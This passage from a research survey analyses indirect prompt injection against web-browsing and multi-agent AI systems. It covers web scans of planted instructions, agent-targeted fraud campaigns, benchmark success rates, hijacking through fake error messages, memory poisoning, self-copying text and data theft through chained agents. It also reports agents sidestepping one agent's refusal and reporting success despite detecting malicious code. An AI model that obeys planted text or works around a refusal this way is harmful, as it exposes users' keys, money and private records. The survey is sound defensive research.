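Chang, Bao and colleagues also tested the effect of the planted text in a multi-agent system. They used real emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company, and ten questions a user with that mailbox might ask, such as a request to summarise a routine procedure. For each question they added one hostile email. They ran the test on Magentic-One, the design with a task ledger, and added an agent that could search the mailbox. The attack succeeded if the system ran a program that sent the user's SSH keys, files that give access to other computers, to an outsider.

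With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, this happened in 72% of trials with one form of optimised email and 80% with another. In a single-agent system with the same model, the rates were 4% and 2%. The researchers suggest that the agent that ran the program trusted it because it came from a teammate. However, they had rewritten the planted text for the multi-agent system, so the difference does not measure only the effect of using multiple agents. The test used only ten questions, repeated five times, and the rates varied considerably between repetitions.

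The researchers ran a comparison without a retrieval step, assuming that the hostile text was already in the context. The multi-agent rate was 58%, lower than with the optimised emails. An experiment that skips retrieval can therefore overstate the risk by counting text that no search would return, or understate it by using text that is less effective than what an attacker would plant.

### How common planted instructions are

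Khodayari and colleagues counted hostile text by searching 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive. A host is a named server, and a large site may have several. The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and searched for them in pages and headers. They accepted every header match as genuine but reviewed page matches by hand or in groups, because tutorials and news articles often quote the same phrases.

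Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems. They were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The page count is much higher than the host count because a site can repeat one instruction on every page. For instance, a request for a story on some subject appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts.

The site's operator had placed 80.6% of these instructions. Another 17.6% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in users' comments. The hotel system can therefore encounter hostile text even on a trustworthy booking site, in a hotel's listing or a guest's review.

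The researchers found another 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet addresses directly. They searched these services for the phrases, so the additional cases help describe such text but not estimate how common it is. In the combined set, 51% of the instructions were in headers, compared with about 45% in Common Crawl alone. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) warns against treating the 51% figure as a property of the web, since it depends on the choice of sources.

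Khodayari and colleagues inferred each instruction's aim from its wording. Some instructions had more than one aim, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Share of 15,387 | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI's output | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Prevent reuse of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
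| Replace the AI's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions were requests for nonsense, such as long strings of random numbers. These and the instructions against reuse suggest that many site owners want to keep AI crawlers away from their material rather than steal from anyone. The fifth group most closely resembles the planted passage on the hotel page. It includes 502 demands for a positive review and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate to automated recruitment systems.

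About 87% of the instructions were invisible to a person using a browser. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. Instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on the rest, and their rate rose sharply among sites ranked below 100,000th. If search engines favour popular sites, an agent will meet planted instructions less often than the page count suggests, though none of these studies measured what agents retrieve.

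The count is also a minimum. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording, many other languages and text inside images. A crawler cannot record a page that a server shows only to AI agents, and Common Crawl contains little content that requires a login.

### Other scans

Andrews examined only the response headers in a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 archive. The sample contained 217,097,223 responses, and 7,959 sites sent a header written for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers were harmless pointers to another resource, most often an llms.txt file. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. The few that asked for a real action could work only if the agent had the required capability, such as access to a database.

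Andrews also found 139 sites with a header that recorded whether the server had classified its visitor as an AI bot, and at 136 of them it had. These sites may not have used the classification, but a server has to identify agents before it can show them a different page.

Injections in llms.txt files are rarer still. In its July 2026 crawl, Common Crawl tried 6,563,125 possible llms.txt addresses and obtained 587,302 analysable text files (*What is actually inside llms.txt*). Only ten met its strictest test for injected instructions, Search Engine Journal reports. A separate scan by Signals Corps found two attempts among 113,457 sites.

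Google searched the page text in Common Crawl and, like Khodayari and colleagues, found that many of its matches were research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google attributes most of the real cases to individual site owners who were experimenting or playing pranks, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Google also found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Khodayari and colleagues note that Google's report doesn't estimate how common injections are, so the number of cases behind that increase is unclear.

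Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did see the same wording on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. By August 2026, criminals were developing such tools, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

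### Two campaigns aimed at agents

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the clearest published cases of attempted fraud, two campaigns that the security company had found by July 2026. Both used search terms to raise a fake site's ranking and hid instructions from human visitors.

The first site posed as documentation for programming software. Its hidden text presented a three-dollar licence key as the fix for an error, so that a coding agent might buy one. The key was fake, and the money would have gone to the attacker. The site also offered the key openly to human programmers. Zscaler found ten GitHub repositories that linked to this site and others like it.

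The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for AI readers to treat it as the official site and rank it first. It also falsely listed the real DeBank as its publisher, in a format meant for search engines. An agent that ignored every instruction on the page could still have accepted that claim.

Zscaler then built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, gave it no spending limit and ran it on 26 models without using real money. On the first site, two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini paid. On the second, no model accepted the fake site when it also had the real one for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when reading it alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when reading it alone.

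### Attempts and losses

Zscaler describes its test results as "measurable real-world impact", but they came from a sandbox. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier schemes. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes financial losses to the two campaigns, although Zscaler identifies no agent that paid or user who lost money.

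The scans cannot show whether users have been harmed, because they examine pages and not the agents that visit them. Evidence of harm would have to come from an agent's records or a user's bank statement, and a user may never learn that a hotel was missing from a comparison. Adding up reports does not help either, since they can overlap. OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, which summarises findings by the security company Palo Alto Networks, includes a domain that Zscaler also lists.

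## When an agent obeys text it was meant to read

A passage planted on a hotel's page does harm only if the searching agent follows its instructions instead of reading it and continuing to compare prices. To measure how often agents follow such instructions, researchers have to define what counts as an injected instruction, and the most obvious definition fails on ordinary web pages.

### Form or authority

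The obvious definition of injected instructions is any sentences in retrieved text that are grammatically commands. Under that definition, a fairly simple program could find them all.

The alternative is to define injected instructions by authority. A passage in the retrieved text is an injected instruction if it directs the agent to take an action and neither the developer nor the user has given the passage's author any authority over that action. The attack succeeds if the passage causes the agent to act as directed.

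An agent obeys a planted instruction only if it acts because of that instruction. If a hotel's web page tells the agent to book a room, but the agent books there because the hotel is the cheapest, it has not obeyed the page, although the result is the same. Experimenters usually avoid this ambiguity by planting an instruction to do something the task would never require, such as sending private files to an outsider.

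A user asks an agent to follow an online recipe and order the ingredients. Nearly every line of the recipe is a command, so the grammatical definition counts nearly every line as an injection. Under the authority definition, these lines are legitimate because the user has given the recipe's author a say in ingredients and quantities. If another line tells the agent to email the user's contacts, that line is an injection, even though the same person may have written it. Because an author has authority only over particular matters, an agent cannot settle the question of authority once for a whole page. Some lines remain unclear, such as one that names a brand of butter. The author may prefer that brand, or the maker may have paid for the mention, and the user's request does not settle whether the author has a say in brands.

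A booking site tells visitors to enter a passport number and accept the terms. The user never mentioned these steps, but the site's operator decides how the form works, and the user wants the booking. An agent can also read the steps as facts about what the site requires and then judge whether the user would accept them. But the operator can lie about what the site requires. Zscaler found a fake licence key presented to coding agents as the fix for an error. This false requirement both misinformed the agents and directed them to pay.

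*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by the security firm Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, includes examples of malicious prompts. A notice at the top asks AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands in it. The notice is itself a command to AI readers from an author with no authority over them, so it meets both definitions of prompt injection. It makes no difference to a well-trained agent, which would not follow the example prompts anyway. The notice also advises against having an AI agent read the page at all. An agent that obeyed this advice after its user had asked for a summary would be putting a stranger's wishes above the user's. It would do better to treat the notice as information that the page contains attack text.

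When a user sends an agent to a hotel's page for facts, the page may instruct the agent to argue for that hotel. Everything on the page can be true, and the user still makes the final choice. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an injection because permission to publish a page about a product does not include permission to direct someone else's agent.

The researchers tested it on synthetic decisions about travel, software and other purchases, each with three options. One option's provider could add text that the agent, running on GPT-5, would read. The text contained no information about the user but directed the agent to favour the provider's option, connect it to the user's needs and offer help with it afterwards. Six models played the users. For each combination of user model and agent environment, of which there were three, the researchers ran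 144 decisions with these directions and 144 with neutral text.

With the directions, the simulated user chose the provider's option more often, by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. The option always met the user's core requirements, but in a third of the decisions it was both worse and poorer value than the alternatives. The provider wrote its text in advance and could not adapt it. Simulated users may be easier to persuade than people, so the size of the effect on real customers is uncertain.

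The authority definition handles these cases better, but it is harder to apply because an agent has to know what the user would allow. It also does not count ordinary advertising as prompt injection, however much the advertising influences the agent's choice.

The grammatical definition also misses some attacks. For example, a page can falsely state that the user has already approved a purchase. The attack works only if the agent treats the statement as having the user's authority, so the statement functions as an instruction even though it contains no command.

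### Why models comply

An instruction's authority depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and a model has to infer both from a single stream of text. Developers also train models to carry out requests. A request on a web page resembles the ones in training, so the model may follow it even though a tag marks the page as tool output.

Developers try to correct this with instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to rank the sources of its instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. The researchers generated training examples in which a lower-ranked source gave an instruction. They trained the model to follow the instruction if it was compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to respond as if it had not seen the instruction if it conflicted with them.

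"The Instruction Hierarchy" makes the simplifying assumption that a model should ignore every instruction in web pages and other tool output. This defines an injection by its grammar, since any instruction in the retrieved text counts as one. The assumption makes training examples easy to produce, but an agent that learned it perfectly could not follow a recipe on a web page when a user asked it to.

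The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples. Its defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and it also resisted some kinds of attack it had not been trained on. But it refused some harmless requests more often.

Such training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise P(y | C; θ), the probability of the desired response y in a context C, across many examples. It does not add a separate input for commands or a check that blocks obedience, and it sets no upper limit on the probability that the model obeys a planted instruction. That probability should fall in contexts that resemble the examples, but whether it falls in other contexts depends on how well the model generalises.

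A ranking also gives little guidance when the instructions do not conflict. If the user asks for a suitable hotel and a hotel's page asks the agent to recommend that hotel, the agent can satisfy both requests. To refuse the hotel's request, the agent has to recognise that the hotel has no authority over the choice, which is a subtler judgement than noticing that a request to steal files contradicts the user's wishes.

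Differences between models suggest that training matters a good deal. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes a study by Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg. The agent could search the web and a company's internal files, and hidden text on a web page contained an instruction to send a secret from those files to an outside server. The researchers made 1,068 attempts on each model with many variations of fixed templates. Some models resisted nearly all of the attempts, others complied consistently, and larger models were not reliably safer.

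### Compliance rates in 2026

The best comparison of different companies' models comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several model developers. Participants in public contests attacked agents that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer through its screen. Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on many models. These attacks are fixed, so the attacker cannot adapt to the model under test.

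Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives results for 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 30.4% of cases against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 used a larger edition with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 9.2% with 15 attempts, the lowest rate of any model from another company, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Opus 5 scored 4.8%, more than double its July figure, so results from the two editions are not comparable.

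These comparisons come from a company that sells one of the products. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protection against injection, but it tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include some protection.

An attack succeeds in this benchmark if it causes an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment. Anthropic's July card likewise defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results. A model could therefore score close to zero and still let a hotel influence its shortlist, as GPT-5 did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

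Anthropic also publishes tests with stronger attackers. The table shows the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1:

| Task | Attempts | Attacker | No injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Program trained on the same scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Writing code | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Same, with longer and more varied training | 56.87% | 12.80% |
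| Operating a computer | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Program trained on the same scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |

In the coding tests, the attacking program had adapted to the scenarios but not to Fable 5.1, because Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged. The safeguards in the first three rows are probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browsing test also used a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

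The browsing row is the closest to a searching agent's situation. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack, so the 2.64% rate covers only attempts in which the agent meets hostile text. The rate per page visited would be far lower, because few pages contain planted instructions. Anthropic considers browsing agents especially exposed because any page, advertisement or embedded document can contain an instruction, and because these agents can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

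The high rates for coding are partly a side effect of another safeguard. When a classifier detects possible misuse of Fable 5.1 for hacking, the product passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger program's successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is weaker evidence for Fable 5.1 than it seems, because the classifier routed the requests and may have left Fable 5.1 with the less dangerous ones. In any case, users are exposed to the rate for the whole product.

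Results for Opus 5 show how much the attack success rate depends on the test. In the coding scenarios, the rate rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, probably because the test now included the handover to Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of the requests. Against the stronger program, the rate was 90.93%, and some of the attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Probes reduced the rate to 18.21%. All these figures are for models that reason before answering. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used such reasoning, so the July figures for that setting are unreliable.

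In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), a team from universities and Mozilla, tested web agents independently of the model vendors. They built a system of agents that observes a web agent at work, chooses where on a site to plant an instruction, and revises the instruction after each failure. In a sandbox with four web applications, three language models and ten harmful goals, it found 44 distinct successful attacks, three of which crossed from one application to another. This count cannot be converted into a success rate, but it shows that an adaptive attacker could still find openings without human help.

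Models change quickly enough to make all these results outdated. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9, ten weeks after the September card.

### From one attempt to many pages

A low rate per attempt can add up. If an agent obeys a planted instruction with probability p each time it reads one, and if the outcomes are independent, the probability that it obeys at least once in n readings is

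P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that the agent resists every time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, p is 0.031. The chance of resisting 100 hostile pages in a row is 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 0.04, so the chance of obeying at least one is about 96%. The next table does the same for two Claude models, using the July benchmark, and compares the formula with the measured result for 15 attempts:

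| Model | 1 attempt | 15, measured | 15, calculated | 100, calculated | 1,000, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 18% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% | 39% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The measured values are lower than the calculated ones, so the attempts were not independent. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that one scenario in five is vulnerable, with a success rate of 15.5% per attempt, and attacks on the other four never succeed. The average is still 3.1%, but because repeated attempts help only against the vulnerable scenario, an attacker with 15 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario succeeds only 18.4% of the time, which is close to the measured 20.0%.

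An older result shows the same pattern more strongly. According to VentureBeat, when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach that level. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

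The calculated columns are therefore best read as upper estimates for an agent that repeatedly meets similar attacks. Results for an agent that meets many different attacks in different tasks should be closer to the calculated values.

The number of hostile pages also has to be realistic. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, an agent would have to read about 12 million randomly chosen pages to encounter 100 planted instructions. Few users' agents will ever read that many pages, but a product with millions of users can reach that total quickly. An attacker who targets a particular kind of search can also raise the rate for people who make such searches.

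For the operator of such a product, the expected number of successes, n × p, is more informative, and calculating it does not require the readings to be independent. At a success rate of 0.2%, a thousand readings of hostile pages lead to two successes on average. If all thousand readings are of the same page, the outcomes may be very uneven, with no successes for most planted texts and hundreds for a few. Anthropic's September card makes a related point about email, where an attacker can send one message to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

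### Can training solve the problem?

The case for optimism is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. In the July browsing test, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios and no safeguards, attacks developed by professional testers succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% of the time against its successor, Opus 5. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, was 0.93%. If training can reduce the rate to an eighth or less from one model to the next, a few more rounds might make injection a minor risk.

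The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* cites an attack success rate of zero across the 129 scenarios, measured on the product with its probes and action classifier switched on. The model alone failed in 11 scenarios, and that result is a better measure of training.

No finite test can show that the rate of breaks is zero, even if it finds none. If the real chance of a break were 2.3% per scenario, and the scenarios were independent, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no break about 5% of the time, since 0.977¹²⁹ is about 0.05. This test also used attacks that someone had already written, so it did not cover new ones.

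Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that developers can eliminate prompt injection, because the weakness lies in the design of language models. Unit 42 concludes that any agent that processes untrusted text remains potentially vulnerable. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in a solution, acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

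A better attack program raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%, with the same 40 scenarios and the same number of attempts. Anthropic warns in its cards that a model can do well against known attacks and fail against new ones. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, some based on training, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

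Anthropic replies that such tests deliberately favour the attacker. The program had trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually does not know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair objection to reading 90.93% as a forecast, but it is less convincing for widely available products, because an attacker can practise on a copy. Syros and colleagues assume such an attacker, who first studies a locally run agent and then plants the finished text on a website.

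Progress has also been uneven. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, failed in 29.7% of attempts in the July browsing test, about 30 times as often as Sonnet 5. Resistance depends on how a developer trains each model and evidently does not come with general ability, so a new release can lose it.

Much of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate, measured with an adaptive attacker against Anthropic's browser extension, as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. That rate might be tolerable for an agent that only summarises news, but if an agent that can charge a card made a million visits to hostile pages, 10,000 attacks would succeed.

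Published evidence supports the optimists' view that training reduces prompt injection, since ordinary attacks now rarely succeed against the best models. But the sceptics are right that it hasn't been eliminated, because no test has shown a model that withstands a determined attacker in every setting. More training would also not settle unclear cases, such as whether a recipe's author may choose the brand of butter. The answer depends on what the user wants, so even a model that ranks its sources perfectly would have to ask them.

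## How injected instructions reach agents that never saw the page

In the hotel system, the searching agent reads web pages but cannot spend money. Purchases go through the payment agent, which never opens a page. This separation protects the user's card only if text from a page cannot affect what the planner tells the payment agent to do. But the planner relies on the searching agent's report, which is based on the page.

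### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a trusted component that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write to a directory that also held the system's billing records. A user without this permission told the compiler to save some output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler had both its own permissions and the user's, and did not track which of them a request relied on.

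Triedman and colleagues explain attacks on multi-agent systems in the same way. A hotel owner has no authority over the payment agent, but the planner does. If the owner's text reaches the planner in a form that leads it to order a payment, the planner has used its authority on the owner's behalf.

Text from a web page gains authority on its way to the planner. It appears under the tool tag in the searching agent's context, but the planner receives it in that agent's report, as the answer to the planner's own request. Unless the designer has added a record of sources, the report doesn't distinguish the agent's conclusions from the page owner's claims. Models also often infer a passage's source from its style, and a summary in the searching agent's prose no longer reads like a web page.

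Vendors' documents give a sub-agent's message no more authority than a web page, but models do not always treat it that way. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) sent models an identically worded forged report by two routes. The models accepted its false claim in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it came from a sub-agent they had called, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from a fellow agent. The route itself therefore made a difference, although 39 trials are too few to measure it precisely. The report contained no instruction, so the test measured whether models trust another agent's findings, not whether they obey its instructions.

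Some instructions first appear when a model writes a summary, without any hostile page. In September 2026, OpenAI updated a report on what it calls self-generated prompt injections, which occur in the summaries models write to condense their context. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines unsupported rules in the summaries agents write when they hand over a task.

### From the page to the payment agent

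The simplest way for an injected instruction to spread is for an agent to copy it. The searching agent includes the planted passage in its report, perhaps because it is quoting the page or because the passage contains an instruction to do so. The planner then receives the instruction in that report, and the attack continues only if the planner obeys it.

A false status report can misdirect other agents even if none of them obeys an injected instruction. Suppose the hotel's page replaces its prices with a fake error message saying that guests must register a card to see the rates. The searching agent reports that it could not get the prices because the site requires a card. The planner's job includes dealing with such obstacles, so it changes its plan and asks the payment agent to register the user's card. The payment agent carries this out as it would any ordinary task from the planner.

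This is control-flow hijacking, because text on a page has changed which agent acts next and what it does. Every agent handled the message as its designer intended it to handle a genuine error. To the planner, the report is false information. But the hotel's owner wrote the message to cause an action the owner had no authority over, so the message is also an injection under the authority definition.

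Triedman and colleagues define the attack in terms of the action trace, which is the sequence of actions in a run. The output of each action helps determine the next. A hostile document hijacks the system if, after an agent processes it, the attacker has chosen all the remaining actions in the trace. The document targets the metadata that an orchestrator uses to plan more than it targets the content the user asked for.

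Injected text can also contain an instruction for each agent that reads it to repeat the text in its output. The text can then spread along a chain of agents, much as a computer virus spreads between machines, and can give different agents different tasks.

### Control-flow hijacking in three frameworks

Triedman and colleagues tested control-flow hijacking in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all released in 2024. In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page. The page led the system to download a file, and a false error message then led it to run a program that would give an outsider control of the user's computer. The researchers had modified the agent that runs code so that it recorded the attempt instead of running the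 program.

They used three versions of the error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran every combination ten times, so each percentage for a single model in this table represents 60 trials:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average of these | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% | 58% |
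| AutoGen, orchestrator without ledger | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% | 64% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% | 58% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% | 45% |

The paper reports average success rates of 45 to 64% for a malicious web page, but four of its five averages do not match its figures for individual models. For AutoGen, it seems to have swapped these averages with those for attacks through a file on the user's computer (listed as 67%, 70% and 77%). Averaging the individual figures gives a range of 49 to 77% for web pages.

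The fixed order had the highest average, although it prevents a page from changing which agent acts next. This is probably because the agent that runs code still gets its turn, and by then the file and the false error are in the shared history. Fixing the order therefore protects the user only if no agent in the sequence can do serious harm.

The attack was much less effective when one page contained both the false error and the program, succeeding 19 to 22% of the time in AutoGen. Using a screenshot of the page's text raised this to 27 to 36%. In CrewAI, the researchers also tried to steal personal data through a web page. This attack took more steps and succeeded in 3 to 27% of trials, depending on which OpenAI models ran the orchestrator and the sub-agents.

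For comparison, Triedman and colleagues planted three injection texts from earlier research, which succeeded 0 to 1% of the time in the four systems where they tried them. They conclude that hijacking is a different kind of attack from indirect prompt injection. But the comparison is uneven, because they wrote their own attack for these systems and took the other texts from work on different ones. Texts adapted to these systems might have succeeded more often.

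### When one agent refuses

A model's refusals of harmful requests did not protect the system running on it. When the user directly asked GPT-4o to run the same kind of program, it refused 72% of the time and never complied. In the web test, systems running on GPT-4o tried to run the program in 58 to 90% of trials.

In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own harmful program, with a comment warning against running it, and the agent that runs code ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead.

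Orchestrators are useful because they look for another way to complete a task when a step fails. If an orchestrator receives a refusal as just another failed step, it may assign the work to another agent. If the refusal stays inside one agent's output, as the warnings did, the orchestrator receives no signal to stop. In one AutoGen run, the system finished describing a harmless file, then explored the folder and found and ran a malicious file that nobody had asked it to open.

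### Demonstrations by Trail of Bits and Unit 42

In July 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reproduced the attack on Google's Agent Development Kit and published several variations. The company's *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* describes a system in which an orchestrator directs one agent that browses the web and another that runs code. When the user asked for a summary of a hostile page, the browsing agent passed a program from the page to the code-running agent, which ran it.

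In another demonstration, a hostile page affected a later task, when the agents were no longer viewing it. The browsing agent could save the user's preferences in a memory, and instructions on one page caused it to save a false preference. When the user later asked about a page on birds, the browsing agent followed that preference and had the code on the page run. Another version used the same memory to send out medical records that the agent had read in between. Trail of Bits also built a loop in which the code-running agent created a new web page and the browsing agent then visited it.

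These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates. It describes hijacking as a variant of prompt injection, which fits the authority definition better than treating hijacking as a separate category, as Triedman and colleagues do.

Unit 42 studied a different attacker, a legitimate user of a company's chatbot. The chatbot was a sample application on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. Its supervisor agent delegated to three others, one each for forecasting energy use, advising on solar panels and managing peak demand. Through the supervisor, the researchers got the solar agent to open a fraudulent support ticket requesting a refund and free credits. They also obtained descriptions of the agents' instructions and tools.

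This was direct injection because the attacker typed the text, but the agent that opened the ticket received it from its supervisor. Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock. The researchers had left Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks off, and it stopped all the attacks when they turned it on.

### Stealing private data through three agents

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, February 2026) tested an attack that needed several agents to cooperate. An orchestrator directed a database agent, which turned questions into database queries, and a notification agent, which sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. Only privileged users could open the private table through the system. The attacker lacked that access but could place text in the public table, for example by submitting a complaint that the company's software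 files automatically.

The attack began when a privileged user asked a harmless question, such as which department an employee worked in. The database agent read the planted instruction while looking for the answer. If it obeyed, it retrieved the social security numbers and told the orchestrator to email them to the attacker. The orchestrator passed this on to the notification agent, which sent them. The access control worked as designed, but the agents used the privileged user's rights to carry out the attacker's instruction.

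Naik and colleagues tried ten attacks on five models from 2025, with 3,000 runs per model. Each attack had one version that used knowledge of the database's structure and one that did not. The versions with that knowledge stole data about once in 4 to 6 user questions with GPT-4.1 mini, once in 9 to 17 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and once in 17 to 23 with GPT-4.1, depending on the size of the database. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked data about once in 500 questions on the smallest database and never on the larger ones. The versions without that knowledge were usually less successful, but they still made the three most vulnerable models leak data.

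Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked data in this test and often described the planted text as suspicious. In a variation without the notification agent, the attack's goal was to copy the private numbers into the public table. When the attacker knew the database's structure, this attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 once in 9 to 15 questions. Naik and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to recognise suspicious email addresses. If so, its resistance depended on a detail that an attacker could change.

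### Text that copies itself

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied self-copying text in chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents refined its output. In one design, every agent saw the complete message history, while in the other, each agent saw only part of the history from the agents before it.

Self-copying mattered most when agents shared only partial histories. Ordinary planted text rarely got past the second agent, because nothing made that agent pass it on. Self-copying text reached agents further down the chain, but it succeeded about 20% less often than with complete histories, because the spread ended if any one agent failed to copy it. When all the agents shared the complete history, copying was less necessary and sometimes counterproductive. For stealing data, which required three agents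 to do different jobs, ordinary text worked better in the longer chains.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of up to 50 agents that met in random pairs. Starting from one compromised agent, the injected text reached every agent after about 5 rounds in a town of 10 and about 11 rounds in a town of 50. It spread this way only when it also got the agents to rate it as an important memory. Without that, other memories displaced it and it died out after three rounds.

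The researchers tested a simple defence that put the sending agent's name in front of each message. Used alone, it reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. The label identifies the agent that sent the text but not the web page it came from. It stopped every attack they tried when combined with a special symbol that distinguished agents' messages from the user's. Both models tested are long out of date, so the experiments mainly show how self-copying text spreads and give little indication of how often it would spread today.

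### Tests on newer models

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent versions of the same system, with the same model, tools and tasks. Both versions used CrewAI and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The multi-agent version had specialist agents for shopping, research, files and other work, and only one agent could see the user's stored passwords.

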